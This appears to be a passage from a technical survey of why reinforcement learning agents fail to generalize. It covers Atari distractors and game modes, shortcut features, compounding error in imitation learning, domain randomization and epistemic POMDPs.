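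Gamrian and Goldberg (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained an agent that scored over 400 points. When they added shapes to the screen that had no effect on the game, such as a rectangle the size of a brick or a few diagonal lines, the agent scored at most 3 points.

Next, they trained a second network to translate pictures of the altered game back into pictures of the original. It learned from two unsorted piles of screenshots, one from each version, which agents without any training had collected. Since no screenshot had a matching partner, the method trained a translator in each direction and required that a picture translated there and back come out unchanged. The playing agent, this time one that scored 302 in the original game, then received the translated pictures with no further training of its own:

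| What they added to the screen | Score on the altered picture | Score on the translated picture |
|---|---|---|
| A rectangle | 3 | 362 |
| A square that moves now and then | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonals | 0 | 338 |

The policy was the same in both columns, so the agent still had a good response to every situation and had lost only the ability to recognize which one it was in. Gamrian and Goldberg used the game score to choose among translators, which slightly inflates the scores in the second column but can't explain a jump from 0 to 300. The score rose even though some translations left out the ball or smudged the bricks.

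Gamrian and Goldberg continued training the agents on the altered game for 60 million frames, with different combinations of layers frozen or reset. At best, the agents learned as fast as an agent trained from scratch. With the rectangle on screen, agents trained from scratch reliably passed 300 points, while previously trained agents struggled to pass 200.

An earlier, often cited Breakout result rests on much less data. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) raised the paddle by a few pixels and tested A3C, the algorithm Gamrian and Goldberg also used. It averaged 0.60 points with a standard deviation of 20. But they had trained it for only 200,000 frames, compared with 43 million for the agent that scored 302, and they averaged the best two of five training runs. They don't report these agents' scores in the standard game, so readers can't tell how well the agents played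 before the paddle moved. The result agrees with Gamrian and Goldberg's but adds little to it.

### Atari game modes

Researchers who design their own alterations may, without meaning to, pick the ones that break an agent. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, avoided this by using modes that the makers of the original cartridges had built in to keep human players entertained. They trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default mode of four games and tested it on other modes. They also trained fresh agents on each of those modes, and they recorded the score of a player that always presses whichever single button works best:

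| Mode | Trained on the default mode | Trained on this mode | Best single button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Freeway, same traffic, harsher penalty for a collision | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Freeway, cars that change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 | 75.8 |
| Breakout, invisible bricks | 43.4 | 67.6 | 1.8 |

In Freeway, a chicken crosses a road and scores a point each time it reaches the top. In the default mode, the trained agent scored 31.4, and pressing only one button scored 23.0. In heavier traffic, the agent scored almost nothing, while pressing only that button still scored 5 points. The agent had therefore lost even the simplest useful behavior in the game.

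Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agent every 500,000 frames during training. Its scores in heavier traffic rose at first and then fell, while its play in the default mode kept improving. They repeated the experiment with L2 regularization and dropout, two of the remedies from CoinRun. Scores rose from 0.2 to 5.8 in one heavy-traffic mode and from 0.1 to 4.4 in the other. Pressing only the single button scores about the same. In Breakout, the same remedies lowered the score from 43.4 to 31.0.

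Regularization helped more when the agent could keep learning. After another 50 million frames in heavy traffic, regularized agents scored 25.4 in both modes. Agents trained from scratch scored 7.5 and 2.5 after 100 million frames. So earlier training can help later learning, which Gamrian and Goldberg did not find in Breakout. The two studies used different algorithms, and Gamrian and Goldberg did not test regularization.

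A later study, *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag et al., 2022), found more transfer. It used all 72 modes of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway, and trained a stronger successor of DQN for 200 million steps. It scored each agent trained on the default mode as a percentage of what an agent trained on the target mode achieved. Most percentages were well below 100, but many were far from zero, and they varied widely between modes. In Space Invaders, widening the player's cannon mattered most. Combinations of changes had effects that could not be predicted from the individual changes.

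In some modes of Breakout, the agent trained on the default game even beat the agents trained on the mode itself. Those modes are timed and show the time on screen where the default game shows the score. Rusu and colleagues stress that the agents trained on each mode were usually not close to optimal, so a percentage above 100 may reflect a weak baseline. Still, their results are a reason not to treat near-zero scores, like those Gamrian and Goldberg found in Breakout, as typical of every change.

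### Features that happen to go along with reward

An agent can also learn to base its actions on parts of the image that are irrelevant to the task, such as the cloud above the saw in the imagined platform game. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports a real case in Sonic the Hedgehog, where the agent earns reward for moving right. Saliency maps, which color the parts of the screen that most affect the network's output, highlighted the timer, scoreboard, clouds and background textures, all of which change as Sonic advances.

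Two experiments supported the maps. An agent that saw only the scoreboard reached the full training reward of 5,000. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average reward on 11 unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for a small network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for a deeper one. These gains were modest, and rewards on unseen levels remained far below 5,000, so the scoreboard explains only a small part of the gap between training and unseen levels.

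To study the effect on its own, Song and colleagues split each observation into two parts:

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h(f(s), g_\theta(s))$$

Here f(s) is the part that means the same in every level, such as the positions of the player and the monsters. g_θ(s) also depends on the state, but in a way that changes with the level θ, as a background does. The function h combines the two into the observed image. The game's rules never change, so any drop in performance on a new level comes from the observation.

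A small example shows how such a loss can leave an agent completely inactive. Suppose the state is a single number x and the correct action equals x. The agent sees x and a background number y, and its action is w₁x + w₂y. In the only training level, y happens to equal x, so any weights that sum to 1 give the correct action. Gradient descent starting from zero weights raises both equally until each is one half. In a new level where y equals −x, the action is x/2 − x/2 = 0 in every state, so the agent does nothing even though it still observes x.

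Song and colleagues proved that in one-step linear control problems, gradient descent can't remove the weight on the background, so a generalization gap has to appear. In their linear control experiments, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of background dimensions.

Larger networks had smaller gaps in most of these experiments. One reason may be that they are worse at learning from the background alone. When Song and colleagues showed agents only the background of a linear control task, a small convolutional network memorized 30 levels, a deeper one memorized 2, and the deepest could not memorize even 2. But in the maze study by Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, larger networks memorized random rewards at least as well as smaller ones. Song and colleagues suggest that the advantage of size may apply mainly to irrelevant features in the observation.

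### The Pong shortcut

Some misleading features are central to the game. In the Atari version of Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the paddle's height is a good proxy for the ball's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents with high scores had learned to place their own paddle by watching the opponent's. When the opponent was hidden but still playing, an agent couldn't catch the ball.

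A saliency map shows which parts of the picture influence the output but not how the network uses them. The maps for Pong looked reassuring because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, and Delfosse and colleagues discovered the shortcut only by changing the game and by building agents whose reasoning people can read. The Sonic maps have the same limitation, so the scoreboard experiments are stronger evidence than the maps.

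### Simplified games and the human comparison

An agent may fail in a harder mode because its policy is poor or because the mode is difficult. In Hero, for example, the agent that scored 82 points from level 5 had reached only level 3, sometimes 4, when it started at the beginning. A control agent trained on the new mode can help distinguish these causes, but only if it learns something, and the control for Freeway's harshest mode scored 0.0.

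Testing an agent on an easier variant of its task can rule out added difficulty as the cause of a failure, without the need for a control agent. For example, a policy that crosses the road by avoiding cars will also cross when all the cars have stopped, so if the agent's score drops there, added difficulty can't be the reason. An early test of this kind used an Amidar board with one segment already filled in.

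*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) provides such tests for many games through HackAtari, a collection of 224 variations on 33 Atari games, most of them simplifications. The games' source code is proprietary, so HackAtari edits the console's memory during play. In one Pong variation, a program tracks the ball's horizontal speed and holds the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball is moving toward the agent. This makes the opponent no harder to beat, but its paddle no longer reveals where the ball is. Other variations remove the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player in Kangaroo, or line up the drifting ice blocks in Frostbite and hold them still.

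To check that the variations are easier, Blüml and colleagues tested people recruited online (the paper gives their number as both 128 and 134) on 15 games, each with one variation. Each person practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes and then played its variation for 15 minutes. Scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, usually by a lot. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where police cars now chased the player constantly but robberies were worth more, and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

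The agents had trained for 200 million frames. Among those that learn from pixels alone, IMPALA, which has a deeper network than the others, lost the least, but it still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 variations. Its average over a wider set of variations stayed above that of expert human players because its scores in the original games were so high.

Two features of the design exaggerate the contrast with people. Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 variations from those on which most agents already did badly and on which the researchers expected people to do well, so "10 of 15" is not an estimate of how often agents fail on easier games in general. The human players were also still learning after half an hour of play, so some of their improvement on the variation may be due to practice, while the agents' weights were frozen.

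"Easier" here also means easier for people. A change that seems to simplify a game for a person can make it harder for a learning algorithm. The fresh agents that Witty and colleagues trained on Amidar boards with fewer enemies collected only 14 percent of the baseline reward. A poor score on a simplified game cannot be explained by added difficulty for a player with human skills, but it could mean either that the agent lost its competence or that it had been pursuing the wrong goal all along. Distinguishing these requires evidence about behavior as well as scores. Researchers continue to build tools for such tests, including *JAXtari* (2026), which provides Atari-style games that users can edit directly.

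### Objects instead of pixels

If unfamiliar pixels lead to unfamiliar features, one remedy is an object-based agent, which receives a list of the objects on the screen, with their type, position and speed, instead of pixels. A background rectangle or a new color is then not part of the policy's input.

Kansky and colleagues tested Schema Networks, which learn rules about objects, on Breakout. Each rule, or schema, gives the conditions under which something happens next, such as a ball changing direction when it touches a paddle. The program finds a reward that is possible in the near future and works backward to the moves that lead to it. With the paddle raised by a few pixels, it averaged 41 points, compared with 36 in the standard game. In another test, some brick colors gave points and others took points away. These colors were mixed together in training but filled separate halves of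 the wall in the test. Kansky and colleagues trained both the Schema Network and A3C until their scores stopped improving, so this comparison is better than the one with the moved paddle. The Schema Network scored 5.8 by aiming at the half that gave points. A3C scored −3.8, or 1.6 when it also received object information, though the scores of all three varied widely. The game had no randomness, and the Schema Network received the exact location of every object.

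Delfosse and colleagues built agents that compute relations between objects, such as the distance from the player to the ball, and choose actions with a decision tree that a person can inspect. To repair the Pong shortcut, they deleted the distance between the player and the opponent from the list, so the agent had to rely on the ball. This fix works well once someone knows which relation is misleading.

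These decision-tree agents lost less than 30 percent of their performance on nine of the 15 HackAtari variations. As expected, color changes barely affected object-based agents in general. But when a variation changed how the game plays, all of them lost a great deal of performance in most cases. Their policies still depended on regularities in the training game, now expressed in terms of objects.

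The way an agent receives positions may account for part of this. Most object-based agents get coordinates measured from a corner of the screen. In the game Asterix, a cauldron just to the right of the player therefore gives different numbers on each platform, and the agent has to learn the same response once per platform. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, instead measured every position and speed relative to the player:

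$$\Delta p_i = p_i - p_{\text{player}}, \qquad \Delta v_i = v_i - v_{\text{player}}$$

They trained agents on 13 Atari games with two kinds of network: a plain one that reads the objects in a fixed order, and a transformer, which treats them as an unordered set. They then tested the agents, with no further training, on HackAtari variations and on games in which they had shifted the whole scene by some pixels. The losses, as percentages of the original score, were:

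| Input | Network | Loss on HackAtari | Loss on shifted scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Convolutional | 7 | 88 |
| Objects, screen coordinates | Plain | 62 | 44 |
| Objects, screen coordinates | Transformer | 30 | 50 |
| Objects, relative to the player | Plain | 7 | 5 |
| Objects, relative to the player | Transformer | 4 | 1 |

The small losses on shifted scenes in the last two rows are expected, because a shift leaves relative positions unchanged. The HackAtari column is more informative, and there relative coordinates removed most of the loss. The two studies used different variations and measured loss differently, so the pixel agent's loss of only 7 percent does not necessarily contradict the earlier study. Blüml and colleagues subtracted the score of random play before comparing, whereas Derstroff and colleagues subtracted the lowest possible score. An agent that drops from 300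 points to 200 in a game where random play earns 150 and the minimum is 0 has lost 67 percent by the first measure and 33 percent by the second.

Relative coordinates work only if the reference point matters to the task. Derstroff and colleagues tested this in a game of tag, where the agent has to catch one target among moving distractors. The agent made 22.4 catches per episode with positions relative to the player and 20.7 with positions relative to the target. With positions relative to a distractor, it made only 0.7, fewer than the 1.8 that the same network made with screen coordinates. A person had to choose the reference point for each game. In the Atari games, the object positions came straight from the console's memory, so the results don't show how well the agents would play if a vision system missed or misplaced an object.

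## Changed physics and errors that build up

If a vision system misplaces an object in one frame, the agent may choose a wrong action. That mistake can lead to others because an agent's actions determine what it observes next, whereas an image classifier's mistake doesn't change which photograph it receives next. A driving agent that steers slightly wrong sees the road from nearer the edge, and if it never trained near the edge, its next action is more likely to be wrong too. Researchers call this buildup of mistakes compounding error. It can turn small mistakes into failed episodes even in a familiar environment, and a change in physics can trigger it even when the first observation looks normal.

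### From one mistake to a lost episode

Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step episode. If it always recovers at once, it spends one step in failure on average. If the first mistake instead takes it into states where it never acts sensibly again, it is in failure at step t with probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and the expected number of steps in failure is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} \left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 37$$

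The same calculation for other error rates and episode lengths gives:

| Chance of a mistake per step | Steps in the episode | Steps in failure, recovers at once | Steps in failure, never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 1% | 200 | 2 | 114 |

When mistakes are rare, doubling the length of the episode doubles the loss for an agent that recovers from them and nearly quadruples it for an agent that doesn't. At an error rate of 1 percent per step, the second agent's loss grows more slowly than this, because about 63 percent of its episodes have already failed by step 100.

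### Learning from an expert's states

The theory behind these numbers comes from imitation learning, in which an agent copies an expert instead of learning from reward. In its simplest form, behavior cloning, a designer records the states an expert visits and the actions it takes there, and trains a policy to predict the action from the state. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of such a policy can grow with the square of the episode length:

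$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

Here π\* is the expert, π the learner, J the expected total cost over T steps, and ε the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and it can spoil at most T steps.

The bound assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1 and that the learner acts in the environment where the expert made the recordings. It assumes nothing about what the learner does in states the expert never visited, so it has to allow for the worst case. With ε at 1 percent and T at 100, it permits an extra cost of 100, the whole episode, whereas the agent that never recovers loses 37 steps. In some problems, though, the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

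Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved a second bound for a learner whose error rate ε is measured on the states that it reaches itself:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u T \varepsilon$$

The new quantity, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. The proof compares a series of hybrid policies in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Letting the learner act for one more step changes the outcome only if it disagrees with the expert at that step, which happens with probability ε on average and adds at most u to the total cost. Replacing the expert entirely takes T such changes.

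If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If u is 5, the 100-step agent loses at most 5. If a mistake is irreversible, such as driving off a cliff, u can be nearly as large as T, and training on the learner's own states no longer helps.

Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the training data that the second bound calls for:

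1. The expert performs the task, and the designer records its states and actions.
2. The learner trains on the recordings.
3. The learner performs the task, and the expert labels every state that comes up with the action it would have taken there.
4. The designer adds the labeled states to the recordings, and the learner trains again on everything.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat, and the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation. The guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to T and a strongly convex loss function, which neural network training generally doesn't have. It also requires an expert who can label states on demand, including states the expert would never have reached.

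Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A policy cloned from a person's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help, because they were all alike and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 new data points each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from farther away. In a third test, a program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its previous guess as an input. Cloning got 83.6 percent of letters right and DAgger got 85.5 percent. The gain was small because the previous guess made up only a small part of the input, so one mistake had little effect on the next guess.

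### When the square is wrong

The T²ε bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead fixed the number of recorded episodes, n, and asked how the loss grows as episodes get longer. They showed that plain cloning needn't do worse than growth in proportion to T if it trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. The extra cost is then at most of the order of

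$$\frac{T \log |\Pi|}{n}$$

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The result assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that the candidates include the expert's policy, and that one policy serves all time steps. With a separate policy for each step, the square returns, and it can also return when the expert acts partly at random.

This is consistent with the older bound, which allows for mistakes scattered so widely that most episodes contain one. Foster and colleagues control the probability that an episode contains any mistake, and a mistake can add at most T to the loss. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, the loss relative to the expert, adjusted for episode length, did not grow as episodes became longer.

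For robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as forces, errors can grow much faster than the square of the episode length. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed systems in which the effect of any push dies out quickly by itself and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Even in these systems, a smooth and deterministic imitator can make errors during execution that are exponentially larger, in the length of the episode, than its errors on the expert's data. For example, a deviation of 0.001 that grows by 10 percent per step reaches about 14 after 100 steps.

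Their proof uses two systems that the recorded data cannot tell apart. The expert's corrections for one system destabilize the other, so a learner that copies them closely enough to fit the data destabilizes one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, random actions and no action at all eventually gave smaller errors than every learned policy. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that policies that commit to several actions at a time did better, and that cloning works if the expert's data are spread widely enough around its usual path.

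Robot experiments suggest that coverage of the state space matters most when data are scarce. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation to pick up a table leg and screw it into a tabletop. Many such policies carry out several actions between observations, which leaves fewer decisions at which errors can build up. With 100 demonstrations from a scripted expert, carrying out four actions at a time worked best. With 200 or more, observing after every action or nearly every action worked best, which suggests that compounding error had become a minor problem. Three rounds of a DAgger variant, each adding 40 corrections, mostly fixed missed insertions and failed screwing, but not runs in which the robot endlessly repeated an alignment motion.

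Low error on the demonstrations still does not guarantee that a policy trained by behavior cloning will succeed once it acts on its own. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists this as a limitation of every variant of the method.

### The same action with a different effect

In its training environment, a reinforcement learning agent learns from the states its own mistakes lead to, as an imitation learner does with DAgger. Random opening moves, like those that helped the Amidar agent, widen that set of states. A change in physics removes this advantage because the same actions now lead to different states.

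In a simple example, an agent has to move a cart to position 0. An action a moves the cart by b × a, and in training b is always 1. The best policy is a = −x, where x is the current position, because the cart then reaches 0 in one step from anywhere. If the test uses a stronger motor, the cart overshoots. With b = 1.5 and a start at position 1, it goes to −0.5, then 0.25, then −0.125, getting closer to 0 each time. With b = 2.5, it goes to −1.5, 2.25 and −3.4, and after ten steps it is almost 58 units from 0.

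The policy responds to each position as it did in training, and the starting position looks normal. But the farther the cart strays, the harder the agent pushes, and each push now carries the cart farther past the target, so the errors grow. Physical changes can also leave an agent too weak, as with the standard controller of Morimoto and Doya, which could not swing up a heavier pendulum.

### Domain randomization

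A common remedy is domain randomization. The designer lists the physical properties that may differ in use, such as mass, friction and motor strength, and sets a range for each. At the start of every training episode, the simulator draws a new value for each property, and the agent plays the episode without receiving those values. The learning algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest average return over all draws:

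$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim p} \left[ R(\pi, \mu) \right]$$

where μ stands for the drawn values, p for their distribution and R for the expected return. After training, the designer puts the policy to use unchanged. Tobin and colleagues (2017) varied the appearance of simulated scenes in this way, and Peng and colleagues (2018) varied the physics, in both cases to prepare for real robots.

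For the cart, suppose the designer lets b range from 0.5 to 2.5. The old policy fails at the upper end, but a gentler one, a = −⅔x, removes at least a third of the remaining distance at every step across the range. However, with b = 1 it leaves a third of the distance after one step, while the old policy left none. The gentler policy also diverges above b = 3, and with b = 4 the distance grows by two thirds at every step.

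An agent with memory can avoid the compromise. If it starts at position 1 with b = 2.5 and applies −⅔, it lands at −⅔. It can work out from the size of the jump that b is 2.5 and reach 0 on the next step.

### Inside and outside the training range

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) tested these options on six simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill and moving a one-legged robot, Hopper, forward by 20 meters. Each task had three versions. The default version had fixed physics, the moderate version drew new physics for each episode from a range around the default, and the extreme version drew values from just outside the moderate range. A pendulum's length, for example, was 1 by default, between 0.75 and 1.25 in the moderate version, and either 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 in the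 extreme version.

They compared two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two additions meant to improve generalization. EPOpt updates the policy using only the worst episodes, in this case the worst 10 percent after a warm-up period. RL² gives the agent a memory of its recent actions and rewards so that it can adapt to the physics it meets. The scores are percentages of successful episodes, averaged over the six tasks:

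| Algorithm | Default training and test | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | 22 | 30 | 21 |

In interpolation, agents train and test on the moderate version. Plain domain randomization did well there, while the two additions often failed to learn even the default task. EPOpt helped PPO on the three tasks with continuous actions and hurt it on the other three.

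The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates: training on default physics and testing on moderate changes, training on default physics and testing on extreme changes, and training on moderate changes and testing on extreme ones. Because it mixes agents that practiced on varied physics with agents that did not, it does not measure how far randomization alone reaches beyond its training range. Packer and colleagues also built in a drop in performance by choosing the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on default physics would struggle in the moderate version and fail in the extreme one.

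The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In Hopper, PPO succeeded in 86 percent of default episodes but scored only 40 in interpolation and 10 in extrapolation. A2C balanced the pole in every moderate episode and scored 94 in extrapolation. Values outside the training range are not always harder. On the hill-climbing car, PPO scored higher in extrapolation (90) than in interpolation (84), because many of the extreme settings combine a light car with a strong push.

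In videos of the two-legged HalfCheetah robot, agents trained on fixed physics ran with a fairly level body. Those trained on varied physics leaned forward, and they took shorter, stiffer strides as the settings became more extreme. They ran more slowly but were harder to topple, and some could get going again after landing on their faces. This is the same compromise as in the gentler cart policy, but with a more complicated body.

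Randomization can prepare an agent only for differences that the designer thought of and the simulator can represent. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) state this limit precisely for imitation. If the changed environment leads the expert into states that never came up in the original one, even unlimited demonstrations from the original cannot determine the right actions in those states. They instead allow the learner to stop. It collects several policies that all fit the demonstrations, runs one, and stops as soon as any of the others would act differently.

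To choose the comparison policies, the method needs recordings of the expert's states in the new environment, but not its actions. With deterministic policies, groups of 20 are enough to keep the average share of recorded runs in which the agent stops too late at about 5 percent. The guarantee counts costs only until the agent stops, so it is better suited to a car that can safely pull over than to a robot halfway through a jump.

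### Robots with unfamiliar bodies

A new body changes the physics more thoroughly than a new friction coefficient. *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (Spraggett, 2025) trained a single policy in simulation to get fallen humanoid robots back on their feet. The seven robots were 0.48 to 0.81 meters tall and weighed 2.8 to 7.8 kilograms. The policy received joint angles, trunk orientation and head height, but no description of the body. Training also randomized mass and motor strength by up to 10 percent and friction by up to 15 percent.

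In the main test, Spraggett trained the policy on six robots and tested it on the seventh, with ten training runs for each held-out robot and 100 episodes per run. The policy succeeded 72 percent of the time on a robot called Wolfgang, though results varied widely between runs, and only 17 to 42 percent of the time on each of the other six. Those six robots can get up, since the shared policy succeeded more than 58 percent of the time on each robot that was in its training set. One robot, NUGUS, did far better with the shared policy (81 percent) than with a policy trained on NUGUS alone (about 20 percent).

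A second experiment varied the number of training robots. Success on Wolfgang rose from 37 percent with one training robot to 86 percent with four, then fell slightly with six. The headline figure of 86 percent comes from a favorable case, with the robot that had transferred best and a chosen set of training robots. On Sigmaban, also held out in this experiment, success peaked at about 40 to 46 percent. Training on three robots with very different bodies, and none with bodies in between, gave at most 16 percent success.

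Spraggett concludes that the training bodies need to cover the range without gaps, which is consistent with interpolation. However, height and weight alone do not explain the results, because Bez2, which is near the middle of the group in both, was among the six robots with low scores.

### Reusing a model of the world

An agent's knowledge of physics can also fail to carry over when the physics stays the same, if the agent has tied what it learned to one place. A world model is a learned predictor of what each action will do, which an agent can use to plan or to practice on predicted experience. The model should still work in a new place if the rules of movement are the same.

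Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, tested this in a four-room grid where the agent can turn left, turn right or move forward one cell unless blocked. They trained two kinds of model-based agent, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, in one room for 100,000 steps, then measured how well the agents' models predicted the result of each action in the other rooms without further training.

When the agent observed its direction and its position on the whole map, prediction errors rose in the new rooms, especially those farther outside the training range. Errors stayed much more stable when it observed distances to the nearest obstacles instead of its position, and observations with both kinds of information gave intermediate results. Mesbah and Wu then moved the training room by 26 or 39 cells without changing its walls or obstacles, and the position-based models still became less accurate.

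Distances are a favorable choice here because they stay the same when a room is moved, just as relative coordinates protected the Atari agents from shifted scenes. A real robot's camera image mixes useful and irrelevant information, and learned features did not automatically separate the two. Mesbah and Wu fitted simple formulas in the training room to read the agent's direction and position from TD-MPC's learned features, but the formulas did not always work in the other rooms.

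These measurements cover one predicted step at a time. In this setup, TD-MPC plans three steps ahead and feeds each prediction into the next, so errors can build up within a plan before the agent moves.

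## Policies that repeat the same wrong action

Compounding errors take an agent into new states, but an agent can also fail without moving. The agent on the five-by-five grid pushed against a wall for 18 steps. Each push was evidence that the move didn't work, but the policy's actions depended only on the current cell, which never changed. Any policy that always picks the same action for the same observation can get stuck this way. Ghosh and colleagues explain why reinforcement learning tends to produce such policies even when training succeeds completely.

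### Guessing the label of an image

Their simplest experiment turns image classification into a game. Each episode uses a single picture from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and the agent guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent guesses again, for at most 20 steps.

Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent to label a limited set of pictures. On a new picture, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label for the rest of the episode. They compared it with one variant that guessed at random after a first miss and another that tried labels from most to least likely. All three performed equally well on the training pictures, but both variants did better than plain DQN on new ones.

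Repeating a wrong guess is consistent with DQN's training objective. A fully known MDP always has an optimal policy that chooses a single action based only on the current state. Because the agent can learn the label of every training image, training never rewards it for having another label to try when its first guess is wrong. Ghosh and colleagues point out that any method that treats the problem as an ordinary MDP will produce the same behavior.

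Suppose a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.6 and a coat with probability 0.4, judging from everything the agent saw in training. The expected returns of some possible strategies over 20 steps are:

| Strategy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | −8 |
| Pick either label at random each time | −1.0 |
| Guess "shirt" with probability 0.55 each time | −0.98 |
| Guess "shirt" first, then pick at random | −0.8 |
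| Guess "shirt" first, then "coat" | −0.4 |

An agent that repeats a fixed guess has a 40 percent chance of being wrong, in which case it loses 20 points. An agent that switches after a miss loses at most 1 point. In a 100-step episode, the expected score would be −40 for the fixed guess and still −0.4 for the agent that switches. With only one guess per picture, both would have an expected score of −0.4, so this problem doesn't arise in ordinary classification.

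The probability of 0.55 is the best that an agent can do if it has no memory of its earlier guesses. If it says "shirt" with probability p each time, it makes (1 − p)/p wrong guesses on average before it gets a shirt right, and p/(1 − p) before it gets a coat right. The expected loss is therefore

$$0.6\,\frac{1-p}{p} + 0.4\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

if we ignore the 20-step limit, which makes almost no difference here. The loss is smallest when p/(1 − p) equals √(0.6/0.4), or about 1.22. In general, the best memoryless policy chooses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its belief in that label.

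### The epistemic POMDP

The agent in this game sees the whole picture but doesn't know the rule that connects pictures to labels, because many rules agree on all the training pictures and differ on new ones. Similarly, after an agent trains on 200 mazes, several different responses to a picture of a new maze may be consistent with what it saw in training.

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is a decision process in which the agent doesn't observe the full state. Ghosh and colleagues treat the unknown environment as the unobserved part of the state. Let D be the evidence from training, and P(M | D) the probability that M is the true environment given that evidence. In their epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" because the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge), each episode works as follows:

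1. Draw one environment M from P(M | D) and keep it for the whole episode.
2. Draw a starting state s from M. The full state is the pair (M, s), but the agent observes only s.
3. Let the agent act, with M determining the rewards and the next states.

The performance of a policy π in this process is its average return over all the environments that remain possible:

$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[ J_M(\pi) \right]$$

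where J_M(π) is the expected return of π in environment M. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this average equals the policy's expected return at test time, so the best policy in the epistemic POMDP is also the best one for generalizing.

The proof assumes that the true environment is drawn from the prior P(M), the probabilities the designer assigned to environments before training. If the prior rules out environments like the one in the test, the two quantities can differ by any amount. The result therefore describes ideal behavior, and it does not show how to write down a sensible prior over video games.

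*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) treats learning from recorded data as an epistemic POMDP and distinguishes this from meta-learning, in which an agent trains to adapt quickly to tasks that actually vary. An epistemic POMDP has one true environment, and only the agent's knowledge of it is uncertain, so meta-learning methods need changes before they apply. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) also treats learning from recorded data as an epistemic POMDP, because the recordings leave parts of the environment unexplored, and has the agent plan at test time.

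### Actions that are best in no training environment

Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map, or it can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95 percent of the time. With enough training, the robot reads the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so it has no reason to peek. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95 percent of new maps correctly, peeking is the better strategy, although it was the worse one in every training zoo.

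Suppose one of two doors gives a reward of 1 and the other gives -1, and looking through a window first to see which is which gives -0.1. In either environment, the best policy opens the correct door at once and gets 1, compared with 0.9 for looking first. But an agent that believes the two environments are equally likely gets 0 on average by choosing a door at once and 0.9 by looking first. Its best policy therefore includes looking, even though looking is not optimal in either environment, and an agent that only chooses between the two environments' best policies would never look.

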